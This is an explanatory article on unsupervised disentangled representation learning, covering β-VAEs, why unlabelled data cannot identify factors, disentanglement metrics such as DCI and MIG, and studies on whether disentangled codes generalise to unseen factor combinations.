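# Generalisation to novel content in unsupervised disentangled representation learning

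## Separate factors, and why they may hold only on the training data

Disentangled representation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model turns an image into a short list of numbers, called the code. Each part of the code should change with one property of the scene and stay the same when the others change. Properties that vary across the data and help determine each image, such as shape, colour and position, are called factors of variation. In the unsupervised version, the model trains on images alone, with no labels marking which images show a heart and no list of the factors.

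Researchers wanted disentangled codes largely so that models could reuse what they learned about each factor in new combinations. A model that represents colour separately from shape should be able to handle a blue ball after seeing blue cubes and red balls. But a code can separate the factors perfectly on the training images and still fail on the blue ball. Part of the reason is logical, so more training data of the same kind won't fix it.

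### The variational autoencoder and its β

Most unsupervised methods start from the variational autoencoder, or VAE, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder turns an image x into a code z, and the decoder turns a code back into an image. Training adjusts both networks to reproduce the input, so the code has to carry the information the decoder needs to do this. For each unit of the code, the encoder outputs a mean and a spread rather than a single value. These define a bell curve, and the decoder receives a random draw from it. After training, people usually use the means as the representation.

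Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, added one adjustable number to this scheme. Their model maximises the following quantity, averaged over the training images:

L = E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

q(z|x) stands for the encoder's bell curves for image x, and the average E runs over codes drawn from them. The term log p(x|z) is the log-probability that the decoder gives to the original image given the code, so it measures reconstruction. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the encoder's curves are from the prior p(z), a fixed reference that gives every unit an independent bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. For a single unit with mean μ and spread σ, it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). This is zero when the unit gives the prior's curve for every image and so carries no information. To distinguish 32 positions, a unit needs narrow curves at well-spaced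 means, and both increase the KL term. The KL term in effect penalises information, and β sets the weight of that penalty. With β = 1 the model is an ordinary VAE.

Higgins and colleagues expected a higher β to separate the factors for two reasons. Limiting the information in the code favours the most efficient description of the data, and if independent factors generated the images, describing them one by one is efficient. The prior also treats the units as independent, which should discourage the code from spreading one factor over several of them. They tested this on 737,280 small black-and-white images, now known as dSprites, which cover every combination of three shapes, six sizes, 40 rotations and 32 by 32 positions. On the group's own disentanglement score, β = 4 reached 99.23%, against 61.58% for the ordinary VAE. However, the reconstructions were blurrier, and the code could lose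 factors that alter only a few pixels. If β is too high, the factors become entangled again because the code has too little capacity for them.

Later work revised the explanation. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018) argues that if the whole code is rotated by a fixed angle and the decoder reverses the rotation before drawing, the reconstructions stay the same. The idealised VAE objective also stays the same, because the standard prior is perfectly round. The objective therefore gives no advantage to a unit that follows horizontal position over one that follows a mixture of position and size. A computational convenience called the diagonal posterior breaks this tie by letting each unit have its own spread but allowing no correlation between units. *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) extends the rotation argument to the β-VAE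 objective and reports no gain from raising β on the same 2D shapes. That result seems at odds with the jump from 61.58% to 99.23%, although the two groups used different scores.

According to *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024), β does play some part in disentanglement, because the diagonal posterior encourages the decoder to let each unit change the image in its own way, and a larger β extends that pressure over more of the code space. The effect is approximate, which may be why VAEs disentangle so inconsistently. It is also local, because the pressure acts where the encoder places its bell curves during training and doesn't directly constrain the decoder anywhere else.

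### What unlabelled images cannot settle

Before asking whether a separated code still works when the data changes, we have to ask whether unlabelled data can identify the right factors. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known answer, which is that it cannot.

For example, if two independent factors follow the same bell curve, a plot of many pairs of their values is a round cloud. Rotating the cloud by 45 degrees leaves it looking the same, but each new coordinate mixes both of the old ones. A second image generator could take the rotated coordinates, undo the rotation and then draw, producing the same images with the same frequencies as the original generator. A code that is disentangled with respect to one set of coordinates is entangled with respect to the other, and a learner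 cannot tell from the images which set is the true one.

The theorem generalises this to any number of factors above one and to any distribution with a density in which the factors are independent. For every such distribution, infinitely many one-to-one remappings leave the distribution unchanged while making every new factor depend on every old one almost everywhere. This is true even of uniform distributions, which a simple rotation would change by moving their corners. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains that the result holds even with infinitely many images.

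The theorem assumes that the factors are independent and that the learner sees only the images, and it allows any generator. Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent factors but did not prove it. Real scenes are more constrained than that, and real networks favour some solutions over others, so the theorem allows success in practice, but only through some bias in the model that happens to suit the data. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models and found that the random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, so whatever helpful bias these models had was unreliable.

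One such bias is the assumption that a small change in one factor always alters the image in a direction at right angles to the change any other factor would make. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) proved that under this assumption, together with some smoothness and regularity conditions, unlabelled data determine the factors, up to their order and the scale on which one measures each. The factors may be statistically dependent, but every combination of their values must be possible. They give the example of a ball on a playing field, whose position can be described by two Cartesian coordinates or by a distance and an angle. On a rectangular field every value of x can occur with every value of y, but the longest distances are possible only at certain angles, so the condition favours x and y.

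The guarantee holds only when the training data include every combination of factors, so it does not apply when a model faces a new combination.

### A grid with one cell missing

*Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) describes an image as x = g(y), where y is the list of factor values and g is the process that generates the image from them. Ideally, an encoder f inverts g everywhere, recovering y from any image x, but training can only check this on images whose factor values occur in the training data. Schott and colleagues point out that even where a method has been proven to recover the true factors, the proof holds only for the training distribution.

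A small example shows how much room this leaves. Take three shapes (square, oval and heart) and four positions along a line, which makes twelve cells. The training set holds plenty of images from eleven of them and none of a heart at position 4. Suppose that training has gone as well as it possibly could, and the encoder gives each image a pair of numbers, one for shape and one for position:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
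|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 3) | (1, 4) |
| Oval | (2, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, 3) | (2, 4) |
| Heart | (3, 1) | (3, 2) | (3, 3) | anything |

On the eleven cells it was trained on, this encoder separates the two factors perfectly. Moving an object along the line changes only the position number, and swapping its shape changes only the shape number. A readout, a simple model trained to predict the factors from the frozen code, needs only one number for each factor and makes no errors. DCI, a disentanglement score based on which parts of the code such a readout relies on, is 1 if the readout ignores the number it does not need. MIG, which compares how much information the best and second-best units carry about each factor, is about 0.95. It falls short of 1 because leaving out a cell makes shape and position slightly dependent in the data, and the true factor values would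 get the same score if used as the code.

The training images did not include a heart at position 4. Given one, the encoder may return (1, 4), which amounts to calling the heart a square, or it may return (3, 3) or (2.4, 0.7). The training loss and every score computed on the seen cells would be the same in each case, because none of them depend on this image. Setting aside a random tenth of the images for testing would not expose the problem, since those images come from the same eleven cells.

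When eleven of the twelve cells are accounted for, a careful reasoner can infer that an unfamiliar image belongs to the twelfth. With two gaps, this inference fails. Suppose hearts are missing at both position 3 and position 4. The training images are then compatible with the ordinary pictures for those two cells, but also with the same two pictures swapped. People reject the swap at once because they already know how position works. That knowledge is a restriction on g that did not come from the training images.

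*Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that if two generators agree on all seen combinations (up to a relabelling of the code) but differ on unseen ones, no method can tell from the training data which is real. Generalisation to new combinations is therefore ill-posed unless one assumes that g belongs to a family in which agreement on the seen combinations forces agreement on the rest. This applies both to models that learn a decoder and invert it and to models that learn an encoder directly.

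The same gap occurs outside image coding. In *Relational Structural Causal Models*, Ejaz and Bareinboim (2026) study traffic scenes in which a car normally brakes if any signal that controls it shows "walk". They compare this with a rule under which the car brakes if an odd number of its signals show "walk". When each car has at most one signal, the two rules produce identical data, so no number of such scenes can distinguish them. When two signals both show "walk" and no pedestrian is crossing, the first rule gives a braking probability of 0.8 and the second gives 0.2.

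The example shows that a perfect score on the training data is no evidence that an encoder will represent the missing cell correctly. A trained encoder may still do so, because it is a smooth function with a particular architecture, and what it learned from the neighbouring cells may well place its output for a heart at position 4 near (3, 4). The way to find out is to hold out that cell during training and then test the encoder on it.

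### Four kinds of novelty

A claim that a model generalises to new content is hard to judge without knowing which sense of "new" applies to the test. The grid is enough to distinguish four of them.

| Kind of novelty | Definition | Example on the grid | Is there a correct code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sample | An unseen image whose combination of factor values did occur in training | Another image of an oval at position 2 | Yes |
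| New combination | Factor values each seen in training but never together | The heart at position 4 | Yes |
| New value | A value of a familiar factor that no training image had | A square at position 2.5, or at position 6 | Yes, if the factor has a natural scale |
| New object or class | A thing of which no image was in the training data | A triangle at position 2 | For position, yes; for shape, nobody has defined one |

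Splitting a dataset at random, as is usual in machine learning, tests a model on new samples but not on the gap in the grid of factor combinations.

Brady and colleagues formally define a new combination as one that did not occur in training, although each part of the scene has a value that it took at some point in training. Whether a combination is new therefore depends on everything the encoder trained on, including unlabelled images.

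A new value can lie between the values in the training data or outside their range, and the second case is called extrapolation. Size and position have an order and a unit, so a tester can determine the right answer and measure how far off the model was. But the encoder is not calibrated outside the training range. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) reports that when cubes appeared in colours absent from the encoder's training data, the mapping from image to code was no longer well defined, and the model always redrew the cubes in colours from its training set. Schott and colleagues found something similar in their models, which tended to predict a value within the training range when a factor fell outside it.

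The new object is the hardest to define, let alone test. The grid places the square at 1, the oval at 2 and the heart at 3, but that order is arbitrary. A triangle could go next to the square because both have straight sides, or at 4, or nowhere. Three shapes do not define a scale of shapes, so there is no true value to compare with the encoder's output and no error to compute. A tester can still usefully check whether the encoder reads the triangle's position in the image correctly, or whether it gives several pictures of the same triangle the same shape code, but neither check shows whether that code is right.

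The difficulty eases when the training data contain many objects of one kind. A model trained on hundreds of chairs may learn a continuous space of chair shapes, in which it can place a new chair sensibly among the old ones. *A simple probabilistic deep generative model for learning generalizable disentangled representations* (Hosoya, 2018) relies on this idea. Hosoya calls what stays the same across several images of one thing its content, such as a person's identity or a chair's shape, and what changes between those images the transformation, such as viewpoint or expression. The same idea explains his doubts about methods that learn from class labels, since a model that stores each class as a separate category has little useful information about a class missing from its training data.

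### What the early studies tested

Hosoya also distinguished a method's ability to disentangle factors from its ability to generalise to novel content. Reviewing the unsupervised methods of the time, he remarked that the β-VAE and InfoGAN studies had examined the first but not the second. InfoGAN trains a generator against a second network and rewards the generator for keeping part of its random input recoverable from the picture.

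In the β-VAE paper, Higgins and colleagues compared models on faces, chairs and 2D shapes, but reported no test on held-out combinations of factors or unfamiliar objects. The closest evidence is a single example in which the model drew an armchair on a round office-chair base, a combination that no chair in the dataset had. This example is a reason to test for generalisation, but it isn't enough to show that the model generalises.

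However, the same group had run such tests a year earlier, in a precursor paper that Hosoya did not cite. In *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning*, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2016) removed whole blocks of combinations from the 2D shapes, such as every small square, and kept about 55% of the images. They then computed their disentanglement score on the excluded combinations. A model with β = 4 did well and a model with β = 0 did much worse. Two details weaken the result. Setting β to 0 removes the penalty on information, so the comparison used a very weak baseline and left out the ordinary VAE. All the paper's scores also exclude the lower half of the results from repeated runs, so they describe only the better outcomes.

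The 2016 paper then took an encoder trained on hearts, ovals and squares and tested it on mushrooms, rectangles and triangles. To make the encoder's codes visible, the researchers connected it to a decoder trained on the new shapes, using a linear map fitted on half of the new images. The reconstructions had the right position, size and rotation but sometimes showed the wrong object. The average pixel error, on a normalised scale, was 0.42 for the β = 4 model and 0.93 for the β = 0 model. This is roughly what one would expect from the grid, since the learned position code still applies to a mushroom but the learned shape code does not. The result was promising for the familiar factors, but the test used only three new objects, and the decoder had trained on them.

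Two further papers from the same DeepMind team, both from 2017, made larger claims for transfer. In *DARLA*, Higgins, Pal and colleagues (2017) built a game-playing agent in three stages. First, a β-VAE learned to encode unlabelled frames. The agent then learned, with the encoder frozen, to collect some objects and avoid others. Finally, it had to act in altered surroundings without further training. In one task it learned to pick up cans and avoid hats in a green room, and was then tested with both objects in a pink room. *DARLA* reports a median improvement of 270.3% across tasks and learning algorithms (given as 2.7 times in its conclusion). In the room task, agents with more disentangled encoders transferred better (correlation 0.6).

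According to a footnote, the first stage of the room task used images of every object in every room, so that the encoder would learn that objects and rooms vary independently. The encoder's training data therefore had no missing cell in the grid, and a hat in a pink room was new only to the part of the agent that chose actions. The result is good evidence that a decision rule built on a separated code carries over to a combination the encoder has seen but the rule has never practised on. It gives no evidence about what the encoder would do with a combination missing from its own training data.

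In a second DARLA task, where a simulated robot arm reached for an object, the encoder did receive new values. The test used object colours that had been held out entirely and camera positions that hardly overlapped with the earlier ones. DARLA again outperformed its rivals in most comparisons. But the reward depended on how close the arm came to the object, so the agent could succeed without a sensible code for the new colours. The term "interpolation" can also mislead, because Higgins and colleagues use it for the room task, while Schott and colleagues reserve it for unseen values that lie between seen ones.

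*SCAN* (Higgins, Sonnerat and colleagues, 2017) came closer to the missing cell. It attached a second network to a β-VAE so that the model could draw a picture from a description such as "white suitcase, blue wall, magenta floor". Each scene had one of 16 wall colours, 16 floor colours, 16 object colours and three objects, which gives 12,288 combinations. The researchers kept 300 of these out of both training stages, including the unlabelled one, and showed that the model could draw a scene from this held-out set. On 50 held-out descriptions, the full model, with β = 53, drew pictures that matched the description with an accuracy of 0.79, compared with 0.82 for descriptions seen in training. With β = 1, the accuracy on held-out descriptions was 0.36.

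This result supports the early hopes, within limits. The 300 combinations are about 2.4% of the total, so nearly every missing combination was surrounded by ones seen in training. A separate classifier judged the pictures, and a colour counted as a match if the right one was among the classifier's top three guesses. The test also ran from description to picture, so it measured whether the decoder could draw a new scene. The accuracy figure doesn't show whether the encoder would have returned the right factors from a picture of that scene.

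## Scoring disentanglement and asking whether the score predicts reuse

The SCAN test measured what a decoder could generate. To assess an encoder, researchers usually encode images whose factors they know and calculate how closely the units of the code correspond to those factors. This gives a disentanglement score, normally between 0 and 1. Researchers often treat a high score as a sign that the code will work on new combinations of factors, but the studies that tested this reached opposite conclusions. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies scored different things and defined "new" differently.

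### How the common scores work

DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, three numbers that come from one procedure. The tester trains a readout to predict each factor from the frozen code, then checks how heavily each readout relied on each unit. The usual readouts are linear models or boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026), for example, used trees trained on 10,000 images and tested on another 5,000. The importance weights form a table R with one row per unit and one column per factor. With M factors, the calculation for unit i is:

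p_ij = R_ij / Σ_k R_ik

D_i = 1 − H(p_i), where H(p_i) = −Σ_j p_ij log_M p_ij

The first line turns the unit's weights into shares that add up to 1. H is the normalised entropy of those shares, which is 0 if the unit matters for only one factor and 1 if it matters equally for all of them. The disentanglement part of DCI is the average of D_i over the units, weighted by each unit's total importance, so a unit that no readout uses hardly affects the result.

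A unit with weights 0.9 and 0.1 on two factors has entropy −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469, so its score is about 0.53. That is low for a unit with nine tenths of its weight on one factor. If the dataset had five factors and the unit had no weight on the other three, the logarithm would have base 5, and it would score about 0.80. DCI values from datasets with different numbers of factors are therefore not comparable.

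Completeness applies the same formula to the columns of the table. A factor scores 1 if a single unit encodes it. *LatentVerse* (2026) describes the standard weighting, in which better-predicted factors count for more. Informativeness measures how well the readouts predict the factors. Many papers report only the disentanglement score and call it "DCI".

The mutual information gap, or MIG, needs no readout:

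MIG = (1/M) Σ_j [ I(z₍₁₎; v_j) − I(z₍₂₎; v_j) ] / H(v_j)

I(z; v_j) is the mutual information between a unit and factor v_j, which measures how much knowing the unit reduces uncertainty about the factor. The units z₍₁₎ and z₍₂₎ are the most and second most informative about that factor, and H(v_j) is the factor's entropy. A position with 32 equally likely values has an entropy of 5 bits. If the best unit carries 4 bits of information about position and the second carries 1, the gap for position is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6.

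SAP (separated attribute predictability) also takes the gap between the best two units, but scores each unit by R², the share of a factor's variance that the unit predicts. IRS (interventional robustness score) is based on the largest change that other factors can cause in a unit while the unit's own factor stays fixed.

These scores can rank the same models differently, so a claim that one model is more disentangled than another means little without the name of the score. In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025), the VAE variant DIP-VAE-II had the highest DCI (0.867) on 3D Shapes, a set of rendered objects in coloured rooms, while a β-VAE had the highest MIG (0.169) and SAP (0.224).

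### Two flaws, and a test on new combinations

Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, showed that a code can improve while its scores fall. Their example uses blue and yellow squares and circles. The first unit is 0 for a blue square, 1 for a yellow circle, and 0 or 1 with equal probability for the other two, so it predicts colour and shape with 75% accuracy each. The second unit is noise. If the second unit changes so that it predicts shape with 70% accuracy, the code has improved, because shape is starting to get its own unit.

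MIG, however, matches each factor with its most informative unit, which is still the first unit for both factors. The only change is that the second most informative unit for shape now carries more information about it, so MIG falls from 0.19 to 0.13. SAP falls from 0.25 to 0.15. The average of DCI's disentanglement and completeness parts also falls, although the disentanglement part alone rises (from 0 to about 0.24 if the importance weight is mutual information). The problem also occurs in trained models. In a β-TCVAE, a variant of the β-VAE that penalises only the statistical dependence between units, one unit was the most informative about both the size and the colour of the objects in 3D Shapes.

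The second flaw is that some scores miss information that several units hold jointly. Suppose two units each take the value 0 or 1, and the object is a square exactly when they differ. Neither unit alone gives any information about shape, but together they determine it. If a third unit also encodes shape, the MIG score can be perfect even though the first two hold a second, entangled copy. Any score that examines units one at a time misses this copy, and so does a linear readout. Boosted trees might find it, so the flaw may not apply to DCI with trees.

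Mahon and colleagues proposed two replacements. Both first pair factors with units to maximise total mutual information, without assigning any unit to two factors. Single-neuron classification (SNC) measures how accurately a factor's own unit predicts it, scaled so that guessing scores 0. In the example above, SNC rises from 0.25 to 0.45, as it should. Neuron knockout (NK) compares how accurately a small neural network predicts the factor from the whole code with how accurately another does so without the factor's own unit. A large drop in accuracy means the rest of the code holds no second copy of the factor.

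For β-VAEs on 3D Shapes, the network given the whole code reached 99.8% accuracy, while SNC was 19.9%. Removing the matched unit lowered the network's accuracy by only 8 points, so the units that were supposed to encode the factors were largely dispensable.

To test whether any score predicts success on new combinations, Mahon and colleagues picked one size and one shape, removed every image that had both, and trained the model on the rest. They then trained a small neural network to predict the factors from the codes of the remaining images and tested it on the removed ones. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with a random test set. They tested five combinations on dSprites, eight on 3D Shapes and six on MPI3D, which shows objects on a robot arm. The table gives the percentage of images with both size and shape correct, where 0 means no better than guessing.

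| Model | dSprites: new combination | dSprites: random test | 3D Shapes: new combination | 3D Shapes: random test | MPI3D: new combination | MPI3D: random test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0 | 89 | 15 | 100 | 2 | 91 |
| β-TCVAE | 0 | 86 | 18 | 100 | 0 | 83 |
| FactorVAE | 1 | 77 | 6 | 98 | 0 | 89 |
| PartedVAE | 0 | 71 | 19 | 96 | 0 | 65 |
| MTD (trained with labels) | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 95 |

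The paper's appendix gives different values for some of the random tests (about 99% for the β-VAE on dSprites), but the contrast with new combinations is stark either way. Even MTD, which was trained on the true factors, failed on new combinations. The failures often affected one factor much more than the other. On dSprites, the β-VAE's accuracy on size fell only from 66% in the random test to 62% on new combinations, while its accuracy on shape fell from 82% to zero.

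The readout may have caused some of the failure, because it wasn't trained on the new combination either. It could have learned, for instance, that small objects are never hearts. Mahon and colleagues doubted this because a linear readout can't easily learn such a rule, yet it usually did even worse. Their argument isn't conclusive, since a linear readout also fails whenever the code represents a factor non-linearly.

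Models with higher scores did better on the new combinations. On 3D Shapes, the correlation was 0.85 for SNC, 0.82 for completeness, 0.80 for MIG, 0.73 for SAP, 0.71 for NK, 0.67 for IRS and 0.47 for the disentanglement part of DCI. But each correlation comes from only six models, two of which used some labels in training. With six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and only those for SNC and completeness do.

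When the three datasets are pooled, giving 18 points, SNC stays at 0.85, while MIG drops to 0.57 and IRS to 0.11. But nearly every model failed on dSprites and MPI3D, so the pooled figures partly reflect how much easier 3D Shapes was. The study is good evidence that a random test set hides the problem, but much weaker evidence about which score to trust.

### Scoring the held-out images as well

As the grid with one missing cell showed, a score computed on the training combinations gives no information about the others. The score can still mislead if it is also computed on the held-out set.

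In the version of the grid with hearts missing at positions 3 and 4, suppose the encoder swaps the two missing hearts' codes, giving (3, 4) for the heart at position 3 and (3, 3) for the heart at position 4. MIG computed on the held-out images alone is perfect for position, because one unit identifies position completely and the other carries no information, but a readout trained on the seen images would get every held-out position wrong. For shape, MIG is undefined, because every held-out image is a heart, so H(v_j) is zero and the formula divides by zero.

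So the tester needs two measurements. The first is the accuracy, for each factor, of readouts fitted on seen images, then frozen and applied to the held-out images. The second is the disentanglement score, recomputed from scratch on the held-out images using only the factors that vary there. If the recomputed score is high but the frozen readouts are inaccurate, the code still separates the factors but no longer represents their values in the same way, as in the swap. If both are low, the code probably no longer separates the factors.

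The size and make-up of the held-out set also affect the result. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) applied the scores to artificial codes they had built to be good or bad in known ways. Every score they tested rose for purely random codes when there were many units and few images. Held-out sets are often small, so a fair comparison uses equal numbers of seen and held-out images and includes a random code as a baseline.

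Removing combinations of factor values makes the factors correlated, and Joshi and colleagues found that correlated factors lower DCI's disentanglement score even for a code that recovers every factor exactly. In another test, the score stayed perfect when a code kept one factor and lost the other nine, because it measures whether each unit encodes a single factor, not whether every factor has a unit. Per-factor readout accuracy reveals the lost factors when the factors are independent.

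Codes of different lengths are also hard to compare. *Disentangled representations of microscopy images* (2025) left DCI out of one such comparison on the grounds that it would be unfair, and reported MIG and OMES, a newer score from Dapueto and colleagues.

### Higher β, higher scores, worse generalisation

Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, ran the most direct test of whether the older scores predict performance on new combinations. They used dSprites, with rotations limited to a quarter turn (184,320 images), and MPI3D-Real, which has just over a million photographs of objects on a robot arm. They randomly assigned one tenth of each dataset to training and the rest to testing. Each image has its own combination of factor values, so every test image was a new combination.

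β-VAEs and β-TCVAEs with ten units trained on the first tenth without labels. Xu and colleagues then froze each model, trained simple readouts on 100, 500 or 1,000 labelled images from the same tenth, and tested them on the rest. The main readouts were linear, with boosted trees as a check. They kept the readouts simple and the labels few on purpose, because a powerful readout with plenty of labels can succeed even if the "code" is just the original image. (Schott and colleagues, who also reported how disentanglement and accuracy correlate, gave their readouts every training label.)

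They also read the factors from three places in each network: a layer before the bottleneck, the ten units of the bottleneck, and a layer after it. The disentangling pressure acts at the bottleneck, so if disentanglement helps reuse, that should be the best place to read from, and a higher β should make it better.

Raising β lowered accuracy on new combinations, and in most cases the best model had β = 0, which puts no pressure on the model to disentangle. On dSprites, the disentanglement scores rose as accuracy fell. SAP, IRS, DCI and MIG had either no correlation or a negative correlation with accuracy, except for a weak positive correlation for DCI on MPI3D-Real. Xu and colleagues got similar scores on the training and test images, so using the test images would not have made the scores better predictors of accuracy.

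Higgins and colleagues found the reverse in 2016, when β = 0 did much worse than β = 4 on held-out combinations. But they measured a disentanglement score, while Xu and colleagues measured whether a readout could recover the factors. A code can do well on one measure and badly on the other. The KL penalty removes information, so at high β the surviving units may align better with the factors while the code as a whole holds less information. If the penalty removes all the information, the disentanglement scores break down too. *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (2026) shows for a linear model that MIG becomes degenerate as the units stop carrying information about the factors.

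The next table gives results on new dSprites combinations with a linear readout. Each cell lists accuracy on categorical factors, then R² on numerical factors, both as percentages. Xu and colleagues tested the emergent-language model against the VAEs.

| Where the code comes from | VAE with β = 0 | Emergent-language model |
|---|---|---|
| Before the bottleneck | 84.3 / 83.9 | 90.6 / 84.6 |
| At the bottleneck | 71.0 / 63.1 | 38.8 / 9.5 |
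| After the bottleneck | 97.9 / 74.0 | 99.9 / 97.9 |

The novelty of the combinations barely affected the linear readout from the bottleneck. It scored 70.9 / 63.1 on unlabelled training images, whose combinations the VAE had already seen, almost exactly the same as on new combinations. Even on the images it had trained on, the readout scored only 73.3 / 64.8. It was perfect when Xu and colleagues gave it the true factor values instead of a code, so the bottleneck did not hold the factors in a form that a linear model could use.

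The random split explains why novelty mattered so little. In this version of dSprites, any two values of different factors, such as one horizontal and one vertical position, appear together in at least 180 images, so a random tenth of the dataset will almost certainly include some of them. A test image was therefore new only in its combination of three or more values, and every pair of values within it was almost certainly familiar. When Mahon and colleagues instead removed one pair completely, accuracy collapsed.

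*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) turns this difference into a scale of difficulty, based on how similar the test combinations are to the training ones, and describes the easiest tests as "almost in-distribution". Xu and colleagues' tests were near the easy end of that scale. They showed that higher scores did not make codes easier to read from few labels, but they did not test how an encoder handles two values that never appeared together in training.

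### Emergent-language models

The model that did best in this study was an emergent-language model, which had no disentanglement penalty. In this kind of model, a "speaker" network turns the image into a message made of discrete symbols from a fixed vocabulary, and a "listener" network rebuilds the image from the message. The symbols have no meaning at first, but training for reconstruction pushes the two networks towards a shared code. Researchers hoped that the symbols would come to stand for reusable parts, as in human language. In the main comparisons, messages had up to ten symbols from a vocabulary of 256.

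The message itself was nearly useless for a linear readout, as the table shows, but the code the listener produced from it gave the best results on both kinds of factor. The advantage was clearest with few labels. It also grew on MPI3D-Real when Xu and colleagues cut the unlabelled training data from 10% to 5%.

Longer messages and larger vocabularies generally helped. Fixing the message length made results worse, and choosing symbols deterministically instead of sampling them made results worse still. The models took longer to train than a β-VAE, at about 11 hours against 3 on one graphics card for dSprites, and 15 against 10 for MPI3D-Real.

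Topographic similarity, a standard score for whether similar inputs get similar messages, had no strong correlation with accuracy either, so there is little evidence that the models generalised because their language was compositional. The benefit may come from discreteness itself. *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (2026) forced a network to choose one option per group of units, and readouts from the resulting symbol-like code generalised well to unseen pairs of categories. That network learned from many labelled tasks, so it is only loosely comparable to models trained without labels.

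Xu and colleagues listed several limits to their study. Both datasets have few factors, and every factor value is equally common. They did not vary the architecture, optimiser or batch size. They also warned that the scores capture only the kinds of composition that people define in advance, and recommended measuring generalisation directly if that is the goal. *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) adds that the negative results came from VAEs that represent each factor by a single number, which leaves open whether another kind of code could be both disentangled and reusable.

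### Evidence from vision transformers

Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, found the opposite relationship in vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. Five of their six kinds of model had first trained on large image collections with captions (CLIP), class labels (ImageNet) or the images alone (DINO, DINOv2 and MAE). The sixth started from scratch. All six then learned to judge whether two objects had the same shape and colour. During this stage, each of the 16 shapes appeared in only two of the 16 colours, so most of the 256 combinations were unseen.

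To measure disentanglement, they searched inside the network for one set of directions that carries shape and another that carries colour. They tested the colour directions on an image of two objects that differed only in colour, replacing the colour part of one object's code with the matching part from another image so that the two objects' codes should match. The score is how often this changed the network's output to "same", averaged with the equivalent result for shape. This measure has little in common with DCI or MIG.

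Networks with higher scores were more accurate on seen combinations, unseen combinations, and completely new shapes and colours. The pattern also held in a harder task, in which the network judged whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation. Lepori and colleagues suggested that Locatello and colleagues had found no benefit in VAEs because many of those VAEs had never become disentangled.

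The correlation is hard to interpret. It rests on six models (five in the harder task), and it also appears on familiar combinations, so the networks with the most disentangled codes may simply have been better at the task overall. The measure also depends on the network giving the right answer after the swap, and a network that can't do the task will rarely do that. We also don't know what the pretrained networks' original training data contained. The new shapes and colours were new to the second stage of training, but the pretraining data for a network like CLIP may well have included similar ones.

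A second experiment comes closer to showing cause and effect. Lepori and colleagues trained networks from scratch with an extra penalty that used shape and colour labels to push shape into one half of the code and colour into the other. On the simpler task, accuracy rose from 76.0% to 86.1% on unseen combinations and from 76.5% to 94.6% on seen ones. The penalty therefore helped the network learn the task in general, but it also widened the gap between seen and unseen combinations from 0.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

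A different penalty, which made the network process each object before comparing them, brought accuracy on unseen combinations to 92.3% without explicitly encouraging disentanglement. On the harder task, the disentanglement penalty alone reached 54.1%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, but the two penalties together reached 77.4%. Disentanglement helped here, but it wasn't the only way to improve generalisation and wasn't always enough.

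Other work on large models mostly finds a similar link, with similar doubts about whether disentanglement is the cause. In *Deciphering the Role of Representation Disentanglement* (2024), Abbasi, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah tested CLIP models on generated images of about 21,000 odd pairings, such as a fluffy warplane or a straw bathtub. They had checked these pairings against several large training sets. Models with higher DCI tended to recognise more of the pairings.

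But the models also differed in size and training data. For several of them, Abbasi and colleagues counted how many of the most important units were shared across factors in 3D Shapes. A large CLIP model from OpenAI had only 3 shared units and scored 52.3% accuracy on the odd pairings, while a smaller one trained on the public LAION collection had 7 and scored 61.1%. The training data may have mattered more in this comparison than the separation of factors.

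More recent studies compare designs instead of correlating scores across many models. *FlowComposer* (2026) reports that removing a module meant to separate attributes from objects lowered performance on unseen pairs in all three datasets. The module helped even though it separated them imperfectly and sometimes discarded useful information. In *GDLAM* (2026), a model that infers actions from video had higher modularity, MIG and DCI than the other models tested and lost the least accuracy on unfamiliar data. It also had the lowest error on familiar data, so its higher disentanglement scores may not explain the smaller loss. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still describes the link between disentanglement and generalisation to new combinations as unclear.

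### Directions instead of units

Part of the conflict may come from the requirement that each factor have its own unit. Suppose a code has two units, one equal to size plus position and the other to size minus position. A linear readout recovers size by adding the units and position by subtracting them, so the factors are perfectly separate, but along diagonal directions instead of along the units. Each unit matters equally for both factors, so the disentanglement part of DCI is 0. MIG is also 0 if size and position are independent and have the same distribution.

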